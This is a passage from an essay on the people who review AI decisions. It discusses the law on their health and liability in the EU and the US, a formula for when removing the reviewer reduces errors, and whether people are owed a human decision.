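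The law and the rules should take effect on 1 January 2027, but in early December the adopted rules were not yet final. Staney also reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about an October draft, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs and asked for at least twelve months to prepare. The complaint about costs is fair, since good review takes paid hours. The statute excludes content moderation and many fraud-prevention activities, so it would do little for moderators and perhaps nothing for some staff who check fraud flags.

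### Does any of this protect the reviewer's health?

The AI Act's oversight articles and Colorado's statute are meant to protect the people affected by the AI, and neither limits the strain of reviewing. A Colorado employee can invoke the statute when an AI system influences a decision about her own job, but not on the grounds that she spends all day checking decisions about others.

The closest protection is in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which national governments had to put into law by 2 December 2026. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. Staff who oversee these companies' automated systems must have the authority to override decisions, and the companies may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This directly addresses Beebe's fear, but it protects overseers' jobs more than their health, and it doesn't apply to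 hospitals or benefits offices.

Employers' general duties fill part of the gap. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety requires employers to protect workers in every aspect related to their work and to assess the risks. They must also adapt work to the individual, to reduce monotonous work and work at a fixed pace. Reviewing AI decisions to a quota fits that description closely, although the directive long predates modern AI. Employers in the EU should therefore already be assessing whether reviewing harms their staff.

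American federal law is narrower. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and moral distress would rarely meet that test. Even under a general duty, as in Europe, a reviewer would have to show that the risk came from the work and that her employer failed to take reasonable steps, and she would have no agreed limit on cases per day to cite.

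### Moving liability away from the reviewer

Under vicarious liability, the hospital pays, but usually only if its radiologist is found negligent. Lawmakers could instead make the hospital liable for harm from its AI-assisted service without requiring proof of anyone's personal fault. The patient would no longer have to prove the radiologist negligent to be compensated, and the cost would fall on the organisation that sets the caseload and the threshold. The hospital could still discipline a reckless employee.

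Making the developer liable puts pressure on the people who can fix the model. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. But the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a claimant who lost only benefit payments would probably have to sue under another law.

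Both approaches have drawbacks. Liable developers would raise prices or avoid risky uses, including some where AI saves lives. Liable hospitals would pay more for insurance, and small ones might not be able to afford AI. Developer liability also gives those involved a new reason to argue about whether the program or the person failed, and the developer's best defence may be that the reviewer should have caught the error.

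For reviewers, holding the institution liable seems the better starting point, provided the hospital can recover money from the developer of a defective product and the contract can't remove this right. The hospital chooses the quota, even if the program is excellent. New Zealand goes further with a public scheme that compensates people for treatment injuries without proof of fault and largely bars them from suing for compensation. This spares clinicians most lawsuits but weakens the financial pressure on whoever caused the harm, so the scheme relies more on regulators.

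Any of these changes could reduce fear of a lawsuit. None would remove agent-regret, because the radiologist would still have signed the report.

### When should the reviewer go?

Sometimes the safest change is to remove the reviewer. In the worked example, she reduces the number of missed problems only if she finds more of those the AI left unflagged than she wrongly dismisses among those it flagged. In the terms of the earlier formula:

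(1 − s) × q > s × d, or s < q ÷ (q + d)

The reviewer catches half of the problems the AI doesn't flag (q) and wrongly dismisses 2% of its correct flags (d), so she reduces the number of missed problems as long as the AI flags less than about 96% of them (s). If the AI flagged 99%, it would miss about two problems a year on its own, while the AI and the reviewer together would miss about five.

However, she also clears nearly all of the 1,089 false flags. If a false flag means one more scan, the hospital might accept the extra scans to find three more cancers. But removing her would do great harm if each false flag meant that a family lost its income. The organisation could also remove her from only part of the job. It might let her clear a flag only when a second person agrees, or stop asking her to look at unflagged cases if her quick look finds almost nothing.

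In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel and colleagues argued that AI alone may outperform doctors who use AI. This is plausible for some tasks and fits some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

A doctor could object that other datasets in the same collection suggest the opposite, and that poor teamwork may reflect a bad workflow. A hospital that hasn't tried giving its doctors more time or showing them where the AI fails doesn't yet know how well they could do. The doctor could add that tests of diagnosis usually start with information already gathered, whereas Hart noticed a catheter that his hospital's protocol hadn't taken into account. These objections are strongest when the doctor has information the AI lacks, and much weaker when a reviewer has ninety seconds to look at the same image as the AI. They will also weaken as AI improves.

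Susienka would object that, regardless of accuracy, a person is owed a human decision about something that could change her life. EU data protection law gives this idea some support, since it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects, and generally lets people contest the ones it permits. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, does not generally require a person to approve every output, so a team that monitors the whole system and can stop it might be enough.

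The case for removing the reviewer is clearest when she has neither the time nor the authority to change anything. She then prevents almost no harm, but she makes the system look safer than it is and can be blamed when it fails. Her employer should give her real power or stop asking for her signature. But if the rule itself is unlawful, removing the reviewer would not improve it, and the organisation might lose the person most likely to object, as Taylor did.

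If an AI system runs without a human reviewer, responsibility should pass to whoever decided to run it that way, and the organisation should name that person before the system starts. Otherwise, people may conclude that the machine decided and that nobody has to answer for it. The named person would probably see harm as a yearly number, which may be easier to live with than a patient's scan. That could help them decide on thresholds more calmly, or it could make them indifferent to the people harmed.

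Removing the reviewer would probably shift the distress to whoever next meets the people harmed. Robodebt largely removed the human reviewer, but social workers such as Taren Preston still had to help the people it harmed. In a hospital, a doctor who had no part in reading the scan would have to tell the patient about the missed tumour. She would have no decision of her own to regret, but if she couldn't explain the error or get anyone to correct the system, she would be in much the same position as Jameton's nurse.
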